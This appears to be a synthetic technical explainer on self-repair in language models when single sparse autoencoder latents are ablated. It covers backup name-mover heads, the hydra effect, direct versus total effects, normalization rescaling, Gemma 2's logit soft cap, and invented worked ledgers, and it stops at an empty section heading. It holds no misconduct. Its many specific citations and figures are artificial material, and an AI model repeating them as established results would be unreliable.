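# Self-repair when ablating single sparse autoencoder latents: measuring it, controlling for it, and judging necessity

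## Sparse autoencoder latents, ablation and the discovery of self-repair

Self-repair occurs when researchers remove one part of a language model and parts later in the computation change their output in ways that offset some of the loss. It is also called compensation or the hydra effect. It complicates mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations, because removing parts is one of the field's standard tests. If removing a part barely changes the model's output, the part may have contributed nothing, or it may have contributed something that other parts then supplied.

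Researchers increasingly test the *latents* of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal state into thousands of these units, many of which track a recognisable word or concept. At OpenAI, for example, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used latents to study the mechanisms behind misaligned outputs. Such explanations depend on evidence that the latents matter, which researchers usually get by removing them. Yet most of what researchers know about self-repair comes from removing whole layers, attention heads or single neurons rather than latents.

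### From the residual stream to the logits

A transformer, the standard type of language model, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. These scores are called *logits*, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves them unchanged.

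The model keeps one long vector per token position, the *residual stream*, between the input and the logits. It starts out as the token's embedding, a learned vector, and every later component adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Layers communicate only by reading from it and adding to it, and the stream itself does no processing. *Attention heads* carry information from one token position to another, and the heads in a layer work in parallel, each adding its own vector. An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and passes the vector through a wide row of neurons. GPT-2 Small, the model in which researchers first observed self-repair, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each, and a residual stream of 768 numbers per position.

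After the last layer the model divides the stream by a *normalization scale*, a number proportional to the stream's size, and multiplies the result by the *unembedding matrix*, which has one row per vocabulary token. With the common variant called RMSNorm, and with $r$ for the final residual stream of $n$ numbers, the logit of token $t$ is

$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{w_t \cdot r}{S}, \qquad S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k^2}$$

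where $w_t$ is the unembedding row for $t$ with the normalization's learned gains multiplied in. LayerNorm, the variant in GPT-2, also subtracts the mean and adds a learned bias. A vector in the stream *promotes* a token when its dot product with $w_t$ is high compared with its dot products with the other rows.

Whatever a component writes stays in the residual stream until something later cancels it. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancelling in some neurons and heads, which appeared to read a piece of information and write its negative back. They guessed that this frees up room in the crowded stream. Later work called this behaviour erasure and made it part of the explanation of self-repair.

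### What it means to remove one latent

Single neurons are awkward units to study. In a small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, examined, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their remedy was a sparse autoencoder. It takes an activation vector $x$ from the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned dictionary:

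$$x = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \varepsilon$$

Each $i$ indexes a latent. Its activation $f_i$ is a non-negative number that the *encoder* computes from $x$. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder subtracts a bias, multiplies by a weight matrix, adds another bias and sets negative results to zero. The latent's *decoder direction* $d_i$ is a fixed vector, the same on every token, and $b$ is a constant. The *reconstruction error* $\varepsilon$ is the part of $x$ that the dictionary does not capture. Training reduces the squared error and penalises large activations, which drives most of the $f_i$ to zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Researchers have since trained SAEs on the residual stream and on attention outputs. Many researchers call latents "features",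 but that word also refers to the concept that a unit supposedly tracks.

To *ablate* a latent is to replace its activation with some other value $c$ during a forward pass. One could do this by feeding the model the SAE's reconstruction with the one activation changed, but then the model would lose $\varepsilon$ too, and the result would mix the effect of the latent with the effect of the SAE's imperfections. The cleaner procedure leaves the error in place. Everything in the sum above then stays as it was except one term, so the edit comes down to

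$$x' = x + (c - f_i)\, d_i$$

With $c = 0$, $x'$ is the model's own activation minus the latent's activation times its decoder direction. The forward pass then continues from $x'$, and the experimenter compares the new logits with the old. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, define their single-latent ablations this way and apply the edit at every token position except the first. The choice of positions matters because attention heads can read the latent's vector at an earlier position and carry it to later ones.

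The usual choices for $c$ are zero (*zero ablation*), the average value over a reference set of prompts (*mean ablation*), and the value on a different prompt (*resample ablation*). Many researchers distrust zero ablation for attention heads, because later components may have come to rely on a head's average output. This objection is weaker for a latent, because a latent that rarely fires is already zero on most tokens. Its value on a random other prompt will usually be zero too.

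Ablating single latents is now routine. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) ablated latents at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small one at a time and recorded the change in every logit. The effect can be hard to predict from a latent's activations. Guo and colleagues give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical method ranked latents by how their activations vary with the output. Zero-ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd, an edit only a quarter as large, raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards as an illustration, and they did not test whether later components had compensated for the first ablation.

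### The backup heads of GPT-2 Small

The discovery of self-repair predates this work on latents. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) sought to explain how GPT-2 Small performs a narrow task they called indirect object identification. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Their main measure was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

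Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each attention head, they replaced its direct contribution to the logits with its output on a matching sentence containing three unrelated names. Only a few heads in the last layers made much difference. Three of them, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10 (counting from zero), pushed the output strongly towards the right answer. Wang and colleagues called these *name mover heads* because they attend mostly to the correct name and copy whatever they attend to. When the heads were given names directly, the input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This evidence suggests that the three heads produce the answer and that removing them should severely damage performance on the task.

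Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three together, mainly to check that they had not missed any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%. (*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a small fall for the same three heads on its own prompts, of 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%.) So Wang and colleagues repeated their search for heads with a direct influence on the logits in the ablated model, and found new ones. They called the eight strongest *backup name mover heads*.

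In the intact model, the eight heads behave in different ways. Four act much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the wrong name, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. A researcher who studied only the intact model would have little reason to group them together, or to think most of them important for the task.

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing. They said they did not know whether the effect existed outside this task.

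### The hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran ablations on a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They replaced the output of one entire attention layer with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the expected answer than before, and late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so the effect does not depend on dropout.

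The Hydra effect is named after the many-headed monster of Greek myth because ablating some attention heads makes others more important. McGrath and colleagues concede in a footnote that the comparison is loose, since sometimes only one head becomes more important and the model, unlike the Hydra, is worse off on average after the ablation.

McGrath and colleagues measured everything by its contribution to the logit of the most likely token. But a layer also writes information for later layers to use, and this information may never affect that logit directly. They thought something downstream might restore it too, and listed as an open question whether there is a hydra effect "for features rather than direct effect on logits". They did not try removing anything smaller than a layer, but named single heads and single directions in activation space as the natural next step.

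Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after ablating attention heads in several model families, on ordinary text rather than one task. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, point out that all of these compensating components were found by ablating first and then looking for what had changed. They argue that the components already oppose the signal before it is removed, so ablation only releases a counterweight.

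None of these experiments ablated an SAE latent, but the architecture gives a reason to expect self-repair there too. Ablating a head subtracts one vector from the residual stream and adds another in its place. Ablating a latent of a residual-stream SAE also subtracts a vector, and later components receive no information about where a vector came from. If they respond to the loss of a head's output, they should respond to the loss of a similar vector that belongs to a latent. The strength of that response is much harder to predict. A latent's vector may be far smaller than what a layer writes. It may also combine what several earlier heads wrote in the same direction, so that ablating it removes the contributions of a component and its backups together, leaving less to do the repair.

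### A small drop that has several explanations

The effect of ablating a latent sometimes matches what its direction suggests. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a latent in the last layer of a two-layer model. The latent's direction promotes the token "board" more than any other, and ablating it across 10 million tokens supported this interpretation. But because the latent is in the last layer, almost nothing after it could react to the ablation.

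In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched a deeper model for latents whose decoder direction lies much closer to one token's embedding than to any other. In a closely related set, chosen by what the latents fire on, the unembedding matrix also ranked that same token first for 89% of the latents. Such a direction directly promotes its token. They then subtracted each latent's activation times its decoder direction from the residual stream wherever the latent was active, and measured the token's logit. For the 13,827 latents for content nouns, the logit fell by 0.063 on average, which lowers the token's odds by about 6%. Only 13% of these latents moved it by more than 0.1. The average fall was larger for number latents, at 0.522.

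The drop is small, but in 178 of the 208 layers that Cho and colleagues tested, ablating these latents lowered their token's logit significantly more than ablating control latents with similar activations. The drop also grows with depth. In one set of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, it averaged 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last, as one would expect if later layers were making up for the loss of an early latent.

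Other explanations also fit. The latent's direct effect on the logit may have been small to begin with, after division by the normalization scale. Other vectors in the residual stream may carry the same token, so ablating the latent removes little information. Cho and colleagues also tracked the logit of the token the latent fires *on*, which for a "board" latent is the score for a second "board" immediately after the first. Text rarely repeats a word this way, and the latent may instead be useful because later heads read from it which word is at this position. Separating compensation from these explanations requires knowing how far the logit would have fallen if nothing downstream had reacted, which Cho and colleagues did not compute.

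## Computing a latent's direct effect and its total ablation effect

To tell whether the model compensated for an ablated latent or the latent never contributed much, an experimenter needs two numbers for the same latent, prompt and answer token. The *direct effect* is how much the ablation changes the token's logit when everything later in the model keeps its original value. The *total effect* is how much the logit changes when everything later is free to respond. Both come from causal mediation analysis, a set of methods for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through intermediate variables. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats this analysis as the field's basis for estimating a component's importance. McGrath and colleagues wrote out the definitions for language models and applied them only to whole layers, but the same definitions work for any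 quantity inside the model, including a latent's activation.

### The direct effect

Suppose the latent fires at the *answer position*, the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. The experimenter runs the model once without changing anything and records the latent's activation $f$ and the final normalization scale $S$. Write $d$ for the latent's decoder direction and $w$ for the answer token's unembedding row, with the normalization gains multiplied in. Zero ablation subtracts $f d$ from the residual stream. If nothing later reacts, the final stream $r$ is short by exactly that vector, and the logit changes by

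$$\text{DE} = \frac{w \cdot (r - f d)}{S} - \frac{w \cdot r}{S} = -\frac{f\,(w \cdot d)}{S}$$

For example, if a latent's activation is 20, the dot product of $w$ and $d$ is 0.75, and $S$ is 30, the latent's direct effect is −0.5. If the experimenter replaces the activation with a value $c$ other than zero, $-f$ becomes $c - f$.

The formula needs no second run, so a single clean run gives the direct effect of every active latent on every token. A latent that clearly points at a token can still have a small direct effect, because the effect also depends on $S$, which measures the size of the whole final stream. Rushing and Nanda cite earlier work that found the stream growing exponentially with depth, so a vector that makes up a large part of the stream in an early layer may be only a small part of it at the end. This could explain some of the growth with depth that Cho and colleagues found,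 even without any compensation.

### The total effect

For the total effect, the experimenter runs the model again, subtracts $f d$ at the same layer and position, and lets every later head, MLP and normalization recompute. Then

$$\text{TE} = \text{logit}_{\text{ablated}} - \text{logit}_{\text{clean}}$$

Measuring single-latent effects requires 32-bit arithmetic, at least from the edited layer onwards. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. The average fall that Cho and colleagues measured for noun latents was 0.063, about the same size as that gap. One can check the code by repeating the ablated run with every later component and the final scale frozen at their clean values. The logit should then change by exactly the direct effect.

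McGrath and colleagues also define an *indirect effect*, measured by leaving the unit intact but giving all downstream components the values they took in the ablated run. If the final scale counts as downstream, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect except for an interaction term, $\text{DE} \times (S/S' - 1)$, where $S'$ is the scale in the ablated run. This term is usually negligible for a single latent, because removing one latent rarely changes the scale by more than a few percent.

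McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation should also damage whatever later components relied on the missing part. The relationship also changed with depth. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect and almost no direct effect, while ablating one of the last layers had little effect besides the direct one. The reason for this difference also applies to latents, since many later components might read an early latent and almost none can read one in the last layer.

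### Where the formula changes

A latent that fires only at earlier tokens has no direct effect on the answer. The logits at the answer position depend only on the residual stream at that position, so the latent can affect them only if an attention head moves information there from the earlier token. In the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", a latent that fires only on "Turkey" has zero direct effect on the logit for "Turkish", however well its decoder direction matches that word. Any effect of ablating it is indirect.

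If the experimenter ablates a latent everywhere it fires, as Guo and colleagues do at every position except the first, the total effect includes what the latent contributed at earlier tokens, while the direct effect covers only the answer position. Subtracting one from the other then mixes compensation with effects unrelated to the direct path. It is cleaner to ablate only at the answer position for this comparison and measure the earlier positions in a separate run.

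Some tools use "direct effect" more broadly. The software package *circuit-tracer*, for example, computes direct effects on the logits for the units of transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. The underlying method holds attention patterns fixed and treats the heads as linear, so a unit at an earlier token can have a direct effect through a head that copies its output forwards. These values do not belong in the formula above.

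The formula also assumes that the SAE's decoder writes straight into the residual stream. For an SAE trained on the output of an attention layer or MLP, that depends on the exact place where its designers attached it. *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on Google's Gemma 2 models, describes an RMSNorm on both the input and the output of every attention layer and MLP. For these models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 SAEs at three kinds of location. The residual-stream SAEs sit after the MLP has added its output, and the MLP SAEs sit after the output norm, so the simple formula holds for both. The attention SAEs sit earlier, on the joined outputs of the heads, before the matrix $W_O$ that maps them into the residual stream and before the output norm. Their direct effect is

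$$\text{DE} = -\frac{f\; w \cdot \big(g \odot (W_O\, d)\big)}{S_a\, S}$$

where $S_a$ is the clean scale of the attention layer's output norm, $g$ holds that norm's gains, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Ablating the latent also changes $S_a$, which rescales everything else the attention layer writes at that position. Keeping $S_a$ at its clean value, as in the formula, assigns this rescaling to the downstream response. In models with LayerNorm, one must also subtract the mean of the entries of the vector that reaches the final stream, because the final norm would remove it.

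After the unembedding, Gemma 2 passes each final logit $o$ through $30\tanh(o/30)$, a *soft cap* that keeps the result between −30 and 30. The direct-effect formula gives the change before the cap. At a capped logit of 15 the curve has a slope of 0.75, so a direct effect of −0.50 before the cap becomes about −0.38 after it. Comparing a direct effect from before the cap with a total effect from after it would therefore make the cap's shrinkage look like self-repair. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compared exact changes in Gemma 2's logits with first-order approximations, with and without the cap, and attributed most of the model's unusual discrepancy to the cap and some of it to the final normalization. The paper tested swaps of hidden states rather than ablations of latents, but the cap applies to both.

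Finally, the logits need *centring*, which means subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary. If a latent adds 0.3 to every logit, the formula gives it a direct effect of −0.3 on the answer, even though removing it wouldn't change any probability. Both McGrath et al. and Rushing and Nanda centred their logits for this reason. Centring replaces $w$ in the formula with $w - \bar{w}$, where $\bar{w}$ is the average row of the unembedding matrix.

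The soft cap also complicates centring. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) points out that shifting all the logits by the same amount before a soft cap can change the model's output, because the cap compresses large logits more than small ones. Centring before the cap therefore discards a common shift that has a usually small effect on the probabilities. For Gemma 2, the total effect on the centred logits after the cap is worth reporting as well.

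### Choosing what to measure

The centred logit of a single token suits the comparison best because it is a sum of contributions once the scale is fixed. Studies differ in which token they choose. McGrath and colleagues used the model's most likely next token, Rushing and Nanda used the token that actually came next in the text, and Cho and colleagues used the token on which the latent fires.

A *logit difference* between two candidate answers needs no centring, because any shift common to both cancels out. A latent's direct effect on this difference uses $w_a - w_b$, the difference between the two unembedding rows, in place of $w$. This isolates how the latent favours one answer over the other, but misses any effect the two answers share. In the sentences about Mary and John that Wang and colleagues studied, a latent that promotes both names equally has no direct effect on the logit difference,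 even if the model would stop predicting a name without it.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) shows how much the choice of tokens can matter. The paper tested steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, on models answering multiple-choice questions. It isolated a part of the vector to which the answer letters A, B and C were sensitive, then relabelled the options. The same part had an effect of 3.042 with A/B/C, 1.134 with X/Y/Z and 0.265 with 1/2/3. Some decline was to be expected because the part was selected on A/B/C, but an elevenfold difference is a good reason to test a latent on more than one form of the answer. A latent's direction might be more or less specific than a steering vector.

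Another common outcome measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the whole distribution over next tokens moves. It can detect effects on tokens that nobody chose to check. But it is a poor basis for measuring compensation, because it is never negative, so it cannot show whether the answer became more or less likely, and it does not split into the contributions of separate components.

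Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, used KL divergence to examine the more basic choice of which token to measure at. Researchers usually pick the token where the latent fires most strongly, but that token depends on the SAE. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, so that each latent had a counterpart in the other five, and changed one training choice at a time. On Gemma-2-2B, the strongest token was the same in two SAEs for only 13.9% of latents, compared with 3.5% expected by chance. Differences between SAEs in a given latent's measured effect accounted for 7.6% of the variance when each SAE was measured at its own tokens, and for no detectable share when all six were measured at the same tokens. On Gemma-3-1B, that share fell from 11.9% to 2.4%.

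Noël also found that dropping special tokens, or dividing the effect by the size of the edit, could each reverse the sign of a comparison. All these ablations were of single latents. The direct and total effects both vary with the token, so they must be measured for the same token, and a published number means little unless the token is reported.

### Recovery over generated text

Researchers who study behaviour often judge the text a model generates. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) added single decoder directions to the residual stream during generation. GPT-5.1 then rated, from 1 to 5, how the result related to the latent's supposed concept compared with unsteered text, and a score of 4 or more counted as success. This method tests whether a latent is useful for steering, but it does not give a total effect to compare with a direct effect, because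 once the intervention changes one word, the model predicts all later words from a different text.

The model can also recover by reading what it has just written, which is easy to confuse with self-repair. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain everyday topics while adding the decoder direction of an unrelated latent at every generated token. In 3.8% of 4,877 responses, Llama-3.3-70B drifted off topic, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and gave a better answer while the steering continued. Four smaller models did so in under 1% of responses, and no model restarted this way in 7,892 trials without steering.

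McKenzie and colleagues then gave the off-topic beginnings to the same model without steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50%. The off-topic words were therefore enough to trigger a restart. On a relevance score, steered text averaged 8.7 with no prefix, 30.4 after an on-topic prefix of matched length, and 54.5 after a natural correction. The correction may simply be unusually helpful context, or something inside the model may also be counteracting the steering, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

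Internal latents play some part in the restarts. Setting 26 of them to zero together cut the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, while ablating random latents with similar activity left it at 4.2%, within the margin of error of the baseline. But this is recovery from an added vector over many tokens, which McKenzie and colleagues distinguish from the silent compensation of the hydra effect. To measure compensation for a missing latent, the experimenter should keep the text fixed and compare the logits in single forward passes.

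### How well decoder directions predict measured effects

The dot product of a latent's decoder direction with the unembedding matrix is one of the terms used to compute its direct effect, and many researchers use it alone to describe what the latent does. Several studies have checked these descriptions by intervening on latents, but most amplified the latents rather than ablating them. Amplification tests whether the direction identifies the right tokens, and only indirectly tests whether the latent is needed.

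In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of describing a latent. The first listed the tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes or suppresses most. The second amplified the latent on 32 random prompts and listed the tokens whose logits changed most. The third, the standard method, used the text on which the latent fires. A language model turned the output of each method into a description. To test a description, they generated three sets of text, one while amplifying the latent and one for each of two random latents. They then asked another language model which set fitted the description, a choice that random guessing would get right 33.3% of the time.

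For residual-stream SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the decoder projection scored 56.5%, the measured logit changes 54.9% and the activating text 49.2%, each ±2.2 points. The projection was therefore about as informative as an actual intervention, and it requires only one matrix multiplication. The projection did worse in early layers. The test was also lenient, since a description could pass if its subject was roughly right, and it didn't measure the size of the effect on any logit.

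In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) tested whether amplifying a latent promotes the tokens its direction points to. They took 100 latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and listed the 20 tokens each latent's direction points to most strongly. They strongly amplified each latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and recorded how far the highest-ranked of those tokens rose in rank and probability. The typical score was close to zero in the first half of the layers and much higher in the last third.

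In one of Arad and colleagues' examples, a layer-22 latent whose direction points to "hair" scored 0.808, and strongly boosting it made the model write "hair" repeatedly. In another, a layer-8 latent whose direction points to "primary" scored 0.000005, and boosting it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Later layers apparently used the early latent as information about the current word to predict the next one, so its effect was indirect and the tokens in its projection were the wrong ones to watch. The near-zero scores could also arise because an early vector makes up only a small share of the final residual stream, or because later components erase it. Arad and colleagues did not compute the direct effects that would help distinguish these explanations. They also ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction, without the error term.

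*Features that Make a Difference* (2024) used a similar design with a control. It added each latent's direction at a fixed size and measured the probability gained by the ten tokens most closely aligned with that direction and, separately, by all other tokens.

Ablation gives a stricter test, and the closest one comes from an image model. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the final block of CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They deleted latents in order of estimated importance and tracked how quickly the matching score fell. A smaller area under the resulting curve means a better ranking. The area was 25.74 for random order, 20.02 for ranking latents by their projection, and 16.76 for ranking by activation times gradient, which estimates a latent's effect on that particular image.

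When Dreyer and colleagues multiplied the projection by the latent's activation, most of its shortfall disappeared. This fits the formula for the direct effect, which multiplies the dot product by $f$. The gradient also corrects for how removing the latent changes the normalization. This experiment had no later layers that could compensate in any other way.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a larger shortfall deeper inside a language model, for a different kind of direction, one identified by a linear probe in the stream at layer 20. Removing the whole direction changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Ablating the 16 latents most closely aligned with it changed behaviour on 6.8%, while ablating 16 latents chosen for both alignment and a strong gradient changed it on 12.1%. Choosing latents by alignment alone therefore missed some that account for much of the effect.

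The direct effect can also miss latents that act by changing where later heads attend. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes how a latent can change what its position attends to, or how much later positions attend to that position, without aligning with any recognisable token. Such a latent can have a direct effect near zero and a large total effect.

### Self-repair as a gap

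With both effects in hand, the obvious measure of compensation is the difference between them. Rushing and Nanda define it this way for attention heads:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total effect, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in what the head directly adds to the logit. For a latent set to zero, $\Delta\text{DE}$ is exactly the direct effect computed above. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

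This measure would be right if the ablated part had only a direct effect and later components reacted only by compensating. But a latent may also have a *mediated contribution*, which is support it gives the answer through later components that read it. Ablation removes that support too, which lowers the logit further and hides some of the compensation. When a head with a positive direct effect had negative self-repair, Rushing and Nanda called it "downstream breakage" and set it aside. Breakage can also be present when the gap is positive, as long as compensation outweighs it.

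An invented example shows how much this can hide. Suppose the answer has a centred logit of 15 in the clean run, and zero-ablating one latent at the answer position shrinks the scale so that $S/S' = 1.0153$. The other changes are as follows, each measured at the clean scale unless stated otherwise.

| What changes | Effect on the answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The latent's own vector disappears (direct effect) | −0.50 |
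| Later components that read the latent give less support | −0.30 |
| A backup head contributes more | +0.20 |
| An MLP that opposed the answer opposes it less | +0.25 |
| *Subtotal at the clean scale* | *−0.35* |
| The smaller scale enlarges what remains | about +0.225 |
| **Total effect** | **about −0.125** |

The last adjustment is 1.53% of the remaining logit, $0.0153 \times (15 - 0.35)$, or 0.225 to the nearest 0.005. It is large for such a small change in scale because it acts on the entire logit, and the latent supplied only a little of that. This is another reason to centre the logits. If the 15 were a raw logit and the vocabulary averaged 5, the adjustment would be about one and a half times what it should be. If the outcome is a logit difference, the rescaling acts only on that difference. For the difference of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, it would add about 0.05.

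The gap between the total and direct effects is −0.125 − (−0.50) = +0.375. The compensation is 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.225 = 0.675. The gap is 0.30 smaller than the compensation because the lost mediated support cancels that much of it.

The direct and total effects are not enough to determine the mediated contribution and the compensation separately. A latent with a direct effect of −0.50 and a total effect of −0.125 might have no mediated contribution and 0.375 of compensation, or a mediated contribution of 0.90 and 1.275 of compensation. If the mediated contribution and the compensation were equal, the gap (total minus direct effect) would be zero, and it would look as if nothing had responded to the latent's removal. When the direct effect is negative, a positive gap sets a minimum for the compensation, but a gap of zero or less sets no useful minimum and does not show that compensation was absent.

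The MLP's entry raises a different difficulty. McGrath and colleagues illustrate it with two toy models in which removing a part leaves the output unchanged. In one, a backup supplies the missing value. In the other, a later part had been cancelling the first part's output and stops once that part is removed. The gap is the same in both, but in the second model the ablated part was making no net difference. If the MLP in the table opposed the answer only because it read the latent, then 0.25 of the latent's support never reached the output of the intact model. This 0.25 can correctly be counted as compensation, since it offsets the ablation, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the latent had been supplying the full 0.80 of direct and mediated support.

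Reporting the direct effect, the total effect and the gap in logits, token by token, is more informative than reporting the percentage repaired, which is the gap divided by the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda tried the percentage for heads and got extreme values, because a head's direct effect is close to zero on most tokens. They had to restrict the analysis to the 2% of tokens where the direct effect was highest and cap the percentages between 0 and 100. The problem is likely to be worse for latents, since many have small effects even where they fire. With a direct effect of −0.01, a gap of 0.05 would count as 500% repair.

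## Measuring how much normalization offsets the ablation

One of the responses in the invented ledger came from the final normalization rather than from an attention head or MLP. Removing the latent made the final residual stream smaller, so the model divided by a smaller number and the logits grew. Rushing and Nanda found this effect in 2024, although they had expected heads and MLPs to explain nearly all of the self-repair they measured. It needs separate treatment because it follows from the arithmetic of normalization, regardless of what the later layers have learned, and experimenters can calculate it exactly.

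### The effect on one logit

Suppose no later head or MLP reacts to the ablation. The final stream changes from $r$ to $r - f d$ and the normalization scale from $S$ to $S'$. The answer's logit was $w \cdot r / S$, and now it is

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{w \cdot r - f\,(w \cdot d)}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{w \cdot r}{S} - \frac{f\,(w \cdot d)}{S}\right) = \frac{S}{S'}\,(\text{logit} + \text{DE})$$

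Subtracting the clean logit gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\text{DE}$$

The second term is the direct effect, slightly rescaled. The first is the change in everything else that supported the answer. If later components react, their changes, measured at the clean scale, are added to DE in the second term. LayerNorm's learned bias adds a constant to each logit after the division, so for models with LayerNorm, "logit" here excludes that constant.

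With RMSNorm, a smaller scale multiplies every logit by the same factor, as lowering the sampling temperature does. This makes the model more confident but doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. Rescaling can therefore restore much of the answer's logit, but it can't return the answer to first place if the ablation moved it to second. If a token's centred logit is negative, rescaling lowers it further, which adds to the measured drop.

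### When removing a latent shrinks the stream

Whether $S'$ is smaller than $S$ depends on two numbers. Let $a = f|d|/|r|$ be the length of the latent's vector as a fraction of the length of the final stream, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the two (in this section $c$ is no longer the replacement value). For LayerNorm, both vectors need their mean entry subtracted first. The scale is proportional to the stream's length, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and

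$$|r - f d|^2 = |r|^2 - 2f\,(d \cdot r) + f^2|d|^2$$

Dividing by $|r|^2$ gives

$$\left(\frac{S'}{S}\right)^2 = 1 - 2ac + a^2$$

The stream shrinks if $c$ is greater than $a/2$ and grows if $c$ is less than $a/2$. With $a = 0.1$ and $c = 0.2$, the right-hand side is 0.97 and $S/S'$ is 1.0153, the ratio in the ledger. For a clean logit of 15 and a direct effect of −0.5, the total effect is $0.0153 \times 15 - 1.0153 \times 0.5$, or about −0.28, so rescaling alone offsets about 45% of the direct effect.

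Along the latent's direction, the final stream has a component of length $c|r|$, of which the latent contributed $a|r|$. The ratio $c/a$ therefore compares the stream's final component in that direction with the latent's contribution. The table varies $c$ and keeps $a$ at 0.1, the clean logit at 15 and the direct effect at −0.5.

| Cosine $c$ | Stream's component along $d$, relative to the latent's own | $S/S'$ | Change in the logit |
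|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | twice as large | 1.0153 | −0.28 |
| 0.10 | equal | 1.0050 | −0.43 |
| 0.05 | half | 1.0000 | −0.50 |
| 0.02 | one fifth | 0.9970 | −0.54 |

In the top row, other components have written in the same direction as the latent, and removing it shortens the stream noticeably. In the second row, the rest of the stream is orthogonal to $d$. In the bottom row, the rest of the stream cancels four fifths of what the latent wrote. Removing the latent leaves the cancelling vector unopposed, so the stream gets longer, normalization shrinks every logit, and the answer's logit falls by more than the latent's direct effect. Normalization therefore adds to the drop when other components mostly cancel a latent, unless those components respond to the ablation.

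The same ratio of 1.0153 adds 0.23 to a single logit of 15, but only $0.0153 \times 3$, or 0.046, to the difference between that logit and one of 12. Identical ablations will therefore show much less self-repair from normalization when a study reports logit differences instead of single logits.

Rescaling matters for small latents too. When $a$ is small, the first term is roughly the clean logit times $ac - a^2/2$. The direct effect is also proportional to $a$, so halving the latent's activation at the same cosine roughly halves both, and the share that rescaling offsets stays about the same. The logit changes from rescaling are also comparable to published effects. A latent with $a = 0.04$ and $c = 0.125$ would change the scale by 0.42%, which moves a logit of 15 by 0.063, the average fall that Cho and colleagues measured for noun latents.

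### Estimates from heads and neurons

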